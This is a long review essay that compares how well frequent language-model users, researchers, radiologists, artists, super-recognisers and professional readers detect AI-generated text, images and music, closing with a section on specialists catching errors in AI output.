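
The researchers began with five readers, one of whom edited AI-written text every day and judged almost every article correctly. They then recruited ten more people who often used language models, had edited their output and had a professional background in writing or editing. These recruits first judged five articles that at most two of the original readers had got right. The five recruits who got at least four right went on to judge the rest of the first 60 articles. Four of those five scored at least 54 out of 60 and joined the original top scorer.

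Six of the ten recruits with the right background therefore did not qualify. Five of them failed on a handful of unusually hard articles and never judged the rest, on which they might have done well. The study shows that some frequent users are excellent detectors, but it does not measure how good a typical one is.

The selection also inflates the first-round scores, since four of the five readers needed at least 90% in that round to stay in the study. The other four rounds used new articles and are a fairer test. Across those rounds, the five readers had an average hit rate of about 86% and a false alarm rate of about 6%, for an accuracy of roughly 90%, which luck in the first round can't explain.

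Frequent use alone doesn't explain why some people detect AI text better than others. One of the four people in the weak group used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, but worked in finance and operations. Three of the five experts used language models only weekly. Writing for a living doesn't explain the difference either, because the other three in the weak group were a writer, a transcriber who also edited, and a tutor who also wrote advertising copy. Professional readers in other studies have also done poorly. In a study listed by Ramos, 63 university lecturers caught 57% of AI texts, and *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes peer reviewers who did not clearly beat chance. The five experts all regularly used language models to help them work on text, and all scored high on the entrance test.

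The articles also came from a narrow genre, polished American journalism. Reader 1 was the only expert who also judged fiction, in a pilot that used stories from Reddit. The published averages imply that this reader caught about 97% of the AI stories. But the human-written stories often contained text-message abbreviations or words in capitals, which made them easier to tell apart from the AI stories.

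### Newer models and ordinary users

Russell and colleagues used text from models no newer than o1-pro, so their results don't show how well frequent users recognise text from the models of late 2026. That text still has patterns that software, at least, can recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. The best models remained accurate on stories from after their training data ended, and the features they cited matched earlier descriptions of AI writing.

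A careful editor might notice the same features, but the readers in this test were language models, which were trained on far more text than any person could read. Even they recognised AI prose less often when a model had written or polished a text based on a person's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it in 81% of such texts, compared with 97% of fully AI-written ones. Russell and colleagues' experiments included no such mixed texts, although editors probably see many of them at work.

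*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and were asked which was human. How often participants worked with AI did not predict their accuracy, whether or not they learned the right answer after each pair. Those who learned the answers were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest.

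This doesn't necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues. Milička and colleagues asked about AI use of any kind, so a student who solved equations with ChatGPT every day would count as a frequent user. Their passages were also only about 100 words long, while the English articles averaged more than 600. A short passage gives a reader fewer chances to notice a repeated word or a formulaic ending.

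Among participants who received no feedback, believing that AI writes grammatically correct text did help. Each additional point of agreement on a seven-point scale went with 26% higher odds of a right answer. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study held the same belief. A few accurate ideas about a model's writing may help more than many hours spent with the model, and people who edit its drafts may be more likely to acquire them. The belief made no clear difference among participants who received feedback, perhaps because the feedback corrected those who started with the wrong idea.

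### What "domain expertise" meant in the news study

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports two findings about AI-written news that seem hard to reconcile. Participants rated each text on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average ratings for AI-written and human-written texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Yet participants with more "domain expertise" judged the source more accurately (r = 0.35).

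The study measured domain expertise by asking participants to rate their own familiarity with fake news, so someone with no experience in journalism or with language models could have scored highly.

Self-rated knowledge of fake news probably predicted accuracy because of the mix of texts. About 98% of them came from language models, so people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable may have scored higher just by being more suspicious, without being any better at telling AI-written text from human-written text (d').

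About 46 of the 2,318 judgements (2 per cent) were of human-written texts, and this small number also weakens the claim that people cannot tell the difference. If those judgements were independent, the data would rule out a large difference in ratings but not a modest one of about 0.3 standard deviations.

The reported sample size is doubtful too. Loth and colleagues say that 1,054 people each judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements, but the p-value they give for political orientation fits a sample of about 240 people. They also used fairly old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They asked participants how familiar they were with AI, which would have been more relevant here, but report no result for it.

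### Suspicion in book reviews

Outside a laboratory, people decide for themselves when to suspect AI, and they often never learn whether they were right. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, or 35%. In each of the seven other categories, which included gardening and American history, the share was at most 5.7%.

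Readers of books about generative AI probably use it more than most people, so the difference could mean that they are better at spotting AI-written books. It could also mean that these books contain more AI-written text, which is plausible because many are self-published. Or the subject might make readers more likely to suspect AI. All 13 accusations concerned three books, and Dibia had no information about the reviewers' experience with AI.

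Some evidence suggests that a book's subject influences whether reviewers blame AI. Dibia examined reviews that complained strongly about shallow content and found that 13.0% of those in three categories of AI and machine-learning books also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% in the non-technical categories. The difference remained when reviewers were about equally disappointed, though the books still differed in other ways, such as their publishers.

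Two of the accusations were certainly false because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One of the books was a machine-learning textbook, whose readers might seem well prepared to recognise a language model's writing. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia analysed in detail, seven gave no evidence. Others cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, though Russell and colleagues' experts believed the opposite. Cheaper or older models may have written some of these books badly, and some reviewers may use "AI" as a general insult for bad writing.

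Survey researchers also have to judge whether participants pasted in a chatbot's answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected a language model in 17.9% of responses. They did not suspect 11 participants whom the researchers' main automatic checks had flagged, and suspected six whom the checks had not. Nobody knew the true source in these cases, so either the raters or the checks could be wrong. The researchers think the raters did well mainly because participants made little effort to disguise their use of AI.

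### Tests of language-technology researchers

Two well-known earlier experiments provide little evidence about researchers' ability to recognise AI text, because neither studied participants' ability to build a language model. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested 780 online crowd workers on text from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 58%. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) analysed an online game in which players tried to find the point where a human-written text became machine-written. Skill varied widely between players and improved over time when they had an incentive.

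Soon after ChatGPT's release, Guo and colleagues compared "experts" with amateurs in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023). According to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the experts were people who often used language models, so this was another comparison of user expertise. The experts judged both single texts and pairs, but the amateurs judged only single texts, so the two groups can be fairly compared only on single texts.

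Wang and colleagues tested 19 annotators who worked on language technology, ranging from final-year undergraduates who had already studied AI-text detection to researchers with doctorates. The annotators judged nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages, each working in their native language, and their average accuracy was 87.6%.

Most examples were pairs of one human-written and one AI-written text, and 87.6% accuracy on such pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. In the two tests that used single texts, accuracy was 80% for Russian academic summaries and 50% for Arabic tweets. One undergraduate judged all the tweets and mistook most of GPT-4o's tweets in two of the four dialects for human ones.

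The pair format can't explain all the high scores. Three researchers got 97% right on pairs of Chinese student essays where both, one or neither could be AI-written, so identifying one essay did not reveal the other. But many clues required no technical knowledge. AI texts contained bullet points and formatting symbols, lacked specific names and dates, and sometimes mixed English into other languages.

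The annotators then wrote better prompts to remove the differences they had noticed. Their average accuracy on the new texts fell to 72.5%. Russell and colleagues also used their readers' clues to disguise text, but the five experts' average accuracy fell less, from 88% on ordinary o1-pro articles to 83% on humanised ones. The two studies used different languages, text types and test formats, so the smaller drop doesn't show that editors are better than researchers at detecting AI text. Wang and colleagues tested no laypeople, so it is unclear how much of the researchers' success came from their expertise.

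### Using or building

Regularly working on text with a language model explains the strongest results better than building one does. Russell and colleagues' experts were editors, writers and a language teacher, and they did not need a background in AI research to do extremely well. Wang and colleagues' researchers also did well, but they had studied language models and read a great deal of their output, so either could explain their scores.

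The humanising experiment also suggests that research knowledge isn't enough to detect AI text. Russell, who studies language models, revised the prompt with colleagues until the articles could get past Russell's own detection. Four of the five hired readers still caught at least 87% of the AI articles in that round. This is only weak evidence, because Russell knew where the drafts came from and was not taking a proper test.

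Some evidence suggests that technical knowledge helps. In Jones and Bergen's chat game, knowledge of language models predicted accuracy, but frequent chatbot use did not. Milička and colleagues found that computer scientists did better than people from the humanities and natural sciences, though only among those who received feedback. Their sample contained just 11 computer scientists, and the large uncertainty in the feedback group suggests that very few of the 11 received feedback. Neither study recorded which participants had trained a model, so neither shows that building one helps.

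As with images, random assignment could separate the two explanations. For two months, one group of new copy-editors would edit drafts from a language model whose weights are public. A second group would edit drafts written by people. A third would learn how the model works, train it further themselves, and read as many of its texts as the first group edited. Afterwards, everyone would judge individual texts written by people, that model and an unfamiliar model.

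If the first group did best, close editing of AI text would matter more than technical knowledge. An advantage for the third group, especially on the unfamiliar model, would be the first good evidence that building models helps. The researchers would have to count everyone's scores, including the low ones.

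## Specialists judging images, music and writing from their own field

Specialists know what genuine examples from their field look like, so they may spot mistakes that outsiders miss. For example, a radiologist who has never used an image generator may still notice that a spine is unnaturally straight. When researchers gave specialists and outsiders the same items, the specialists usually did better, sometimes by about the same margin as the AI specialists on StyleGAN faces in 2019. But these specialists still missed many fakes, and more years on the job seem to have helped little.

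### Radiologists and AI-made X-rays

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published the best-known medical test in *Radiology* in March 2026 (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*). Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 154 X-rays of various body parts, half of them genuine and half made by ChatGPT. They first rated image quality and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven (41%) said that some images were AI-made. After learning the purpose, the radiologists classified each image as real or AI-made with an average accuracy of 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%).

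The 41% is a share of people and the 75% is a share of images, so they do not show that a warning raised detection from 41% to 75%. Chingarande (2026), in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, mistakenly writes that the radiologists identified 41% of the synthetic images without prompting. A radiologist who became suspicious of a few images could count towards the 41%, and nobody measured how many individual fakes the radiologists would have caught without a warning. With only 17 people in the sample, the true share of radiologists who would notice something without a warning could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

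Individual accuracy after the warning ranged from 58% to 92%, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). On another set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by a specialised model called RoentGen, average accuracy was 70%. RSNA reports 62% to 78% as the individual range for this set, but the abstract gives those figures as a confidence interval, so RSNA probably mislabelled them.

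Radiologists caught a much smaller share of fakes from newer generators in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study used two general-purpose image models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. For each of 320 real chest X-rays that showed disease, each model made one fake from a written description alone and another from the description plus a healthy person's X-ray. Four radiologists judged all 1,600 images one at a time, without knowing how many were fake. They caught 45.0% of the fakes and called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake.

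The low hit rate came largely from a reluctance to call an X-ray fake. The two rates imply a sensitivity (d') of about 1.3 and a criterion (c) of about +0.8, a strong bias towards answering "real". An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would score about 74% on a balanced set, almost the same as Tordjman's radiologists. The bias lowered accuracy considerably because 80% of the images were fake. The four radiologists were right 55% of the time, while answering "AI" every time would have scored 80%.

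A second test supports this reading. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the fakes he or she had missed among those that had started from a healthy X-ray, pairing each fake with a real X-ray showing the same disease. The radiologists now identified the fake in 82% of pairs. Pairs are easier to judge than single images, and the radiologists had seen the images before, but they could evidently see differences in many fakes that they had accepted as genuine.

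The radiologists caught 34% of the fakes made from a healthy person's X-ray, compared with 56% of those made from text alone. Among the 320 gpt-image-2 fakes based on a healthy X-ray, the radiologist with four years of experience caught 15, while the other three, who had 13 to 20 years, caught between 95 and 146 each. Four radiologists are too few to show that experience explains the difference.

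Other medical tests show how much the result depends on the images. The d' and c values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Images and judges | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 4 radiologists | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| Colon polyps, 53 endoscopists | 66% | 20% | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Knee X-rays, 15 radiologists and surgeons | 60% | 37% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
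| Scans of pituitary tumours, 2 neuroradiologists | 19% | 17% | 0.1 | +0.9 |

The polyp results come from *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, which tested doctors from 14 countries. The earlier knee study is *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, by Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues (2022). The two neuroradiologists in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* could hardly tell real scans from fakes. They called nearly every scan real, so they identified most of the real ones correctly but missed most of the fakes.

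### What a warning changes

Before the radiologists in Tordjman's study learned its purpose, they were looking for disease, much as they do in their normal job. Radiologists who see a plausible fracture in a fake image can write down a diagnosis and have little reason to question where the image came from.

Ignoring the possibility of a fake is also reasonable when fakes are very rare. Suppose that one X-ray in 1,000 is fake and that a radiologist has a d' of 1.3. To make as few mistakes as possible, the radiologist should answer "AI" only when an image looks at least 999 times more typical of a fake than of a real X-ray. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the best threshold then lies this many standard deviations above the midpoint between the two bell curves:

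ln(999) / 1.3 ≈ 5.3

The average fake is only 0.65 above the midpoint, so the radiologist would almost never call an image fake. If half the images were fake, the best threshold would be at the midpoint, and the same radiologist would catch about 74% of the fakes. Learning that fakes are common can therefore greatly raise the hit rate even if the radiologist gets no better at telling fakes from real images.

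A warning may also improve sensitivity, because people who know that some images are fake can examine texture and symmetry instead of looking only for disease. Tordjman and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they did not ask anyone to classify individual images before the warning. The radiologists had also seen the 154 images once before classifying them.

Warnings seem to matter in conversation too. Ramos lists an experiment by Kober and colleagues in which 21 women exchanged messages with either a person or an AI. Accuracy was 85% when the women knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% when they did not. Most of the experiments on specialists warned all participants, so the results probably overstate how much the same people would notice at work.

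Permanently warning doctors about fake X-rays would lead them to flag many real ones. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and radiologists had the hit and false alarm rates that Wang and colleagues measured, only about one in 170 of the X-rays they flagged would be fake.

A specific hint could be more useful than a general warning. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, Higaki, Kawada and colleagues (2022) tested nine cardiologists on charts of blood flow in the heart muscle, some of them made by a GAN. None had heard of GANs. Each judged ten charts, and their average accuracy was 61.1% (55 of 90). Six months later, they repeated the test after being told that the fakes had slightly blurred colours, and accuracy rose to 80.0% (72 of 90). The six-month gap makes the hint a more likely explanation than practice, but no group repeated the test without it. Using the hint required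 no knowledge of the heart, so people outside cardiology might have improved too.

### Subject knowledge and years of experience

None of these medical tests included laypeople, so they do not show whether doctors had any advantage. *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) used microscope images of mouse kidney tissue to compare 526 undergraduates at German universities who had experience with such images and 290 who had never seen one. The groups were similar in age. Each student judged eight real images and eight generated by Stable Diffusion.

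The experienced students got 69.3% right and the others 54.5%. Each group was as accurate on real images as on fake ones, so the difference was in sensitivity (d' was about 1.0 for the experienced students and 0.2 for the others). This is good evidence that knowing the subject helps. The gap of 0.8 is close to the 0.9 gap between AI specialists and other people on StyleGAN faces. Ten of the experienced students classified all 16 images correctly, and none of the others did. If the experienced students had all been equally skilled, about two of them would have got perfect scores by chance.

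Hartung and colleagues made some of the fakes with a model trained on only three real images and others with a model trained on 15. Fakes from the 15-image model were harder for everyone to identify, but the experienced students' lead was about the same on both kinds.

More experience has not clearly helped radiologists or gastroenterologists detect generated images, though Hartung and colleagues plausibly expect that a senior pathologist would do better than the students in their study. Tordjman's radiologists had between 0 and 40 years of experience, but their accuracy did not correlate with it. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists averaged 61.2%, with no significant difference by level of training. A student who has looked at many kidney samples has a sense of what is normal that a beginner lacks, but another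 20 years of practice may add much less because doctors almost never see labelled fakes.

### Fakes that break the rules of medicine

Subject knowledge should help most when a fake shows something impossible. The GAN that Prezja and colleagues used sometimes produced knees with exaggerated or anatomically wrong structures. Every specialist recognised the least convincing fake, but 86% accepted the most convincing one as real. The average accuracy of 61% doesn't show this variation between images. The five orthopaedic surgeons scored 65% and the ten radiologists 59%, but with groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance.

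The kind of specialist may also matter. In Tordjman's study, radiologists specialising in bones and joints did significantly better than the others. The fakes often had overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures, sometimes affecting only one side of the bone, which a bone specialist would be well placed to notice. Wang and colleagues found that fakes of a collapsed lung were the easiest to detect, at 55%, compared with 39% for pneumonia. They suggest that the models had difficulty reproducing the fine line at the edge of the lung, although they did not record which clues the radiologists used.

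Specialists can also know a rule without applying it. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four pictures of faces with vitiligo, a disease in which patches of skin lose their colour. Three were photographs and ChatGPT had made the fourth. Eight of nine trainees recognised the fake, compared with eight of 22 experienced dermatologists. All three leading vitiligo specialists in the experienced group thought it was real.

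When the researchers revealed which picture was fake, those three specialists all pointed out that the hair in the white patches had kept its colour. In real vitiligo, it often turns white too. None of the trainees mentioned the hair; they said that the texture looked wrong or the picture seemed odd. The specialists had the relevant knowledge but used it only after learning the answer. Faults are much easier to find at that point, so their explanations do not show that they could have detected the fake by looking more carefully.

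The published accuracies imply that the experienced dermatologists wrongly called about 61% of the real photographs fake, compared with 44% for the trainees. This weakens Shapiro and colleagues' suggestion that the experienced group recognised the disease quickly and did not question the picture. The researchers took the photographs from a stock library, a news article and a patient-information page and did not control their lighting or resolution, which may have misled people.

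The result is weak evidence that experience harms detection, because it depends on one fake and the experienced dermatologists were also older. The three leading specialists' score of zero out of three is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 63%.

### Artists and other visual professionals

The largest comparison of specialists and the public is *Organic or Diffused* (2024), a study of art by Ha, Passananti and colleagues. They collected human works in seven styles, such as anime, watercolour and photography, and used five image generators to produce matching pictures. Each participant judged 20 images. The last two columns below are derived from the published error rates.

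| Judges | AI images caught | Human works called AI | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 online workers | 59% | 41% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 13 artists practised at spotting AI images | 85% | 21% | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The professional artists led the public by 0.9 in d', the same as the AI specialists' lead in 2019. They were better on both AI-generated and human-made pictures, so they were not just more suspicious. But motivation probably accounts for some of the gap. The artists volunteered through artists' groups on social media, and many probably cared a lot about AI imitations of their work, while the online workers were paid about two dollars for ten minutes. The artists also spent longer on each image.

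The 13 practised artists combined knowledge of art with experience of identifying AI images. The researchers chose them for that experience, so their scores show what a selected group can do. The published percentages exactly match 200 judgements, 123 of AI images and 77 of human works, so their 83% accuracy has a margin of error of at least five points. They very likely caught more AI images than the other professionals did, but their false alarm rate was not clearly different. Their higher detection rate is consistent with a benefit from seeing labelled fakes. To measure that benefit separately, researchers would also need to test people with the same practice but no training in art.

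The artists' advantage varied by style. Professionals scored 22 percentage points higher than the public on anime but only 9 points higher on oil and acrylic paintings. For anime, they most often mentioned hands, hair, eyes and lines that were inconsistent.

Ha and colleagues showed the practised artists six AI images that had fooled many other professionals and asked how they would identify them. Several answers were about what a medium allows. Watercolour is transparent, so a painter cannot put a white highlight over a dark area with watercolour alone. One supposed sketch mixed pencil and charcoal marks in a way the artists thought unlikely. Like the vitiligo specialists, the artists knew the images were fake when they gave these explanations. The rules also have exceptions, since some watercolour painters add highlights with opaque white paint.

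Human artists also break rules, usually by accident. The practised artists called a painting of a moonlit bedroom AI-made because the latch in the window's shadow was slightly out of place, but this was a human painter's mistake. Many of the 13 were frustrated to learn that they had taken human errors for signs of AI. A specialist who knows more rules can find more violations, including in genuine work by beginners.

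People who know art may be harder to fool with altered images than software that examines pixels is. Ha and colleagues altered some images with Glaze, a tool that subtly changes artists' pictures to protect their style from imitation. The best commercial detector, Hive, caught 97% of unaltered AI images but only 79% of altered ones, compared with 91% for the practised artists. Hive was still slightly more accurate overall because it rarely mistook human work for AI.

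A broader group of visual professionals had a smaller advantage. *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) compared 71 people who had studied or worked in fields such as photography, film, design and advertising with 90 people who had not. The professionals correctly identified 62.1% of the AI images and 82.6% of the human-made ones, compared with 60.3% and 74.9% for the others. These figures imply a d' of about 1.2 for the professionals and 0.9 for the others.

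Most of the professionals' lead therefore came from trusting genuine images. All eight of those images came from one stock-photo library, and people in design or advertising may have been familiar with its style. The researchers report no significance test for the difference in source detection. Ramos also notes that neither work in the media nor image-editing experience had a significant effect in the experiment by Högemann and colleagues. People may learn more about AI art from painting and drawing than they learn about AI photographs from a general career in visual media. The difference could also come from the motivation of the artists who volunteered.

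### People with exceptional memory for faces

Super-recognisers owe their skill with faces mainly to perceptual ability, not professional training. In *Too good to be true*, James Dunn and colleagues tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated people whose skill with faces was above average but unexceptional. Each participant judged 100 photographs of white adults and 100 AI faces, after the researchers had removed fakes with obvious flaws.

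*Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the comparison group 50.7%, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. A randomly chosen super-recogniser would do better than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 65% of the time. This difference is useful for selecting a large team but is a poor reason to trust any one super-recogniser, and some people in the comparison group outscored many of the super-recognisers.

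The super-recognisers also scored 15 percentage points higher than a more typical sample, which would put that sample at about 42%, below chance. Untrained super-recognisers also outperformed typical participants in Gray and colleagues' training experiments.

Dunn and colleagues used face-recognition software to measure how close each face was to an average face, and AI faces tended to be closer. The super-recognisers were more likely to call faces near the average AI-made. The comparison group did not use this clue, but paid more attention to age and often assumed that older faces were real.

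Super-recognisers were more often right when they felt sure, but in the comparison group confidence was unrelated to accuracy. In UNSW Sydney's announcement of the study, Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, attributes this to experience with popular tools. She says people who have used ChatGPT or DALL·E think they know what AI faces look like, but those examples are less realistic than faces from the most advanced systems. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers also improved accuracy, while combining those of eight other participants did not. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, but it cannot help much when people are mostly guessing.

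The clue may not work for every generator. *Human Detection of AI-Generated Faces and Voices is Not Domain-General* used faces from a diffusion model and people of several ethnic backgrounds. Participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the fakes, so someone who treated an ordinary-looking face as suspicious would have done badly. Super-recognisers might notice a different clue in such faces, but the advantage Dunn and colleagues measured may depend on how their AI faces were made.

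### Musicians

There is much less evidence about music. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) asked listeners to compare a human-made song with an AI-made one. Some were volunteers initially recruited from the music and computer science departments of a Brazilian university, and others were paid online workers. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing. This suggests that including some people from a music department does not guarantee a good result, but it does not show how well musicians do. If a fifth of the listeners had been musicians who were right 60% of the time and everyone else had guessed, overall accuracy would have been 52%.

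Musical training could help people judge some of the clues they use to identify AI music. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes an experiment by Déguernel and colleagues in which people associated AI tunes with excessive repetition, rigid structure and unusual harmonies. They expected human tunes to have more variation and ornamentation and to be playable on an instrument. A fiddler can judge much better than a layperson whether a tune would be awkward to play on the fiddle, much as the watercolour painter knows what the medium allows, whereas anyone can hear repetition. Such knowledge would help less with electronic music, which nobody needs to be able to play by hand and which listeners already tend to attribute to AI.

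Musicians, like practised artists, could also mistake human work for AI output. A repetitive tune with strange harmonies may be a beginner's work or a composer's deliberate choice. A fair test would give musicians and other listeners the same songs, including unpolished human ones, and report how often each group mistook those for AI-made songs.

### Professional readers

People who judge writing for a living often do little better than chance at identifying its source. The studies in this table come from Ramos's review.

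| Judges | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 raters for a physical therapy degree | Personal statements | 97% and 99% right |
| 5 medical professionals | Reports on spine scans | 78% right |
| 17 admissions readers for a medical school | Personal statements | 56% right |
| 20 oral and facial surgeons who review papers | Full research manuscripts | 54% right |
| 60 trainee teachers | Essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 49.9% right |
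| 20 university language instructors | Translations from English to Arabic | 28% of machine translations caught |
| 2 expert poets | Poetry | Both identified the AI poem |

Other professionals had similar trouble. Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists could not reliably tell AI advice from experts' replies to newspaper readers' questions. Eight experienced reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery struggled to tell AI abstracts from human ones in their own specialty. The German university lecturers who caught 57% of AI texts also recognised 64% of human ones, a d' of about 0.5. They did better than chance but far worse than the frequent users of language models in the experiments by Russell and colleagues.

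These studies show that working in a field is not enough to make someone good at detecting AI output. Most of them tested only professionals, so they do not show whether laypeople would have done worse. One reason professionals miss AI text may be that they learn to look for quality, and language models write polished text. In three of the studies, evaluators often thought the AI documents were both human-written and better. An admissions reader who takes fluent writing as a sign of a strong applicant could easily take it as a sign of a human author too.

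A personal statement also contains little that a specialist can check against the rules of their field. Knowing anatomy won't help a surgeon decide whether an applicant made up a story about a grandmother's illness. A report on a spine scan contains more claims that could sound wrong to a specialist. The five medical professionals who read such reports were right 78% of the time, though some AI reports were indistinguishable from human ones, particularly for readers outside the specialty. This fits the idea that specialists detect AI output more easily when it breaks the rules of their field, but a group of five that included a radiologist, a general practitioner and a surgeon is too small and mixed to establish it.

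The two raters with near-perfect scores also agreed closely with each other (kappa = 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so their scores are hard to attribute to luck. At least two people could recognise these particular statements, but the result doesn't show how many other raters could. Even if the two were a random sample, their success would be compatible with as few as 22% of raters being that good.

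Differences in the texts probably explain much of the gap between those two raters and the 17 medical-school readers, since both groups judged personal statements. One simple prompt can produce dozens of statements with the same structure, which a reader soon learns to recognise. More varied prompts would remove that clue. Eight surgeons who read personal statements for a training fellowship could not tell generated statements from human-written ones either.

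The poets' perfect score is much weaker evidence. If each poet made a single choice between two poems, two people guessing would both be right a quarter of the time. Researchers would need more poets and many poems to learn whether poets can recognise AI poetry, because almost anyone could recognise a single AI poem if it were bad.

The language instructors recognised only 28% of the machine translations, but this doesn't show that they did worse than guessing, because that also depends on how often they called human translations machine-made. If they did so 28% of the time, their d' would be 0, and the low figure would just reflect a strong leaning towards "human". If they did so only 10% of the time, their d' would be about 0.7, better than that of the German lecturers. They would have done worse than guessing only if they called more than 28% of the human translations machine-made, perhaps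 because they expected a machine's Arabic to be clumsy.

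## Subject specialists looking for errors in AI output

Experiments in medicine partly support the expectation that specialists have a larger advantage at finding errors than at recognising AI output. Experienced radiologists reject more of an AI system's wrong suggestions than beginners do, but these suggestions still make many experienced radiologists less accurate.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants had trouble telling whether GPT-3 or a person had written a health-related tweet. The participants also rated false tweets by GPT-3 as true more often than they did false tweets by people.

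### From noticing an error to correcting it

Suppose a language model drafts a memo for a client injured at work in England, and the memo lists the time limit for suing as six years. The usual limit for personal injury is three. The lawyer reviewing the memo has to notice that the figure might be wrong, check it, decide whether to trust the memo or the statute, and correct the figure. If any of these steps fails, the client may miss the deadline.

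Errors are harder to notice in a language model's writing than in a person's because the model's mistakes look tidy. Careless people tend to leave signs such as misspelt names, sums that don't add up and paragraphs that stop halfway, and a lawyer who finds these in a junior colleague's memo will read the rest more closely. A model's sentence about a deadline is equally polished whether the deadline is right or wrong. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a memo that leaves out the deadline contains no false sentence about it.

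To check a model's answer, a specialist needs a way to find the right answer that doesn't depend on the model. A lawyer can look up the statute, but a radiologist deciding whether a shadow is a tumour has to rely on a personal reading of the scan, which the model's answer may already have influenced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to check. Results from radiology may therefore exaggerate the problem for lawyers who only need to confirm that a cited case exists.

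Specialists who have checked an AI's answer must still decide which answer to believe, and scepticism about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians gave a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified by their sensitivity to it. Most physicians gave more doses to the supposedly sensitive patients and judged the drug more effective for them. Neither their attitudes to AI nor their opinions of its reliability made a clear difference. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a similar result for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

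Specialists who correctly reject a model's answer may still replace it with another wrong one. A doctor may correctly reject a model's diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, but then make a different wrong diagnosis. Experiments that count only how often people reject wrong advice don't measure these errors.

### What outsiders cannot look up

Domain expertise would matter much less for checking AI output if outsiders could find the right answer by searching the web. Rein and colleagues tested this with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, while specialists who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions where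 they later recognised a mistake. The outsiders had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

Each question had four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. If participants guessed at random whenever they couldn't work out an answer, the outsiders worked out about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. Domain expertise therefore gave a large advantage in checking answers. The test is weaker evidence about noticing errors, because participants knew that every question needed their full attention. An overseer reading a long, fluent report does not know which sentences need half an hour of checking.

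When Rein and colleagues released the test, GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly above the outsiders and well below the specialists. The outsiders would therefore have been poor overseers of its answers. That comparison is now out of date because later models have improved substantially. Many developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist reviewers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Rein and colleagues chose those questions for the gap between the two groups, so results on the subset exaggerate specialists' advantage in knowledge.

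### Wrong suggestions about scans

Knowing the right answer helps an overseer catch an AI's error only if the AI's answer doesn't change the overseer's mind. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, and saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

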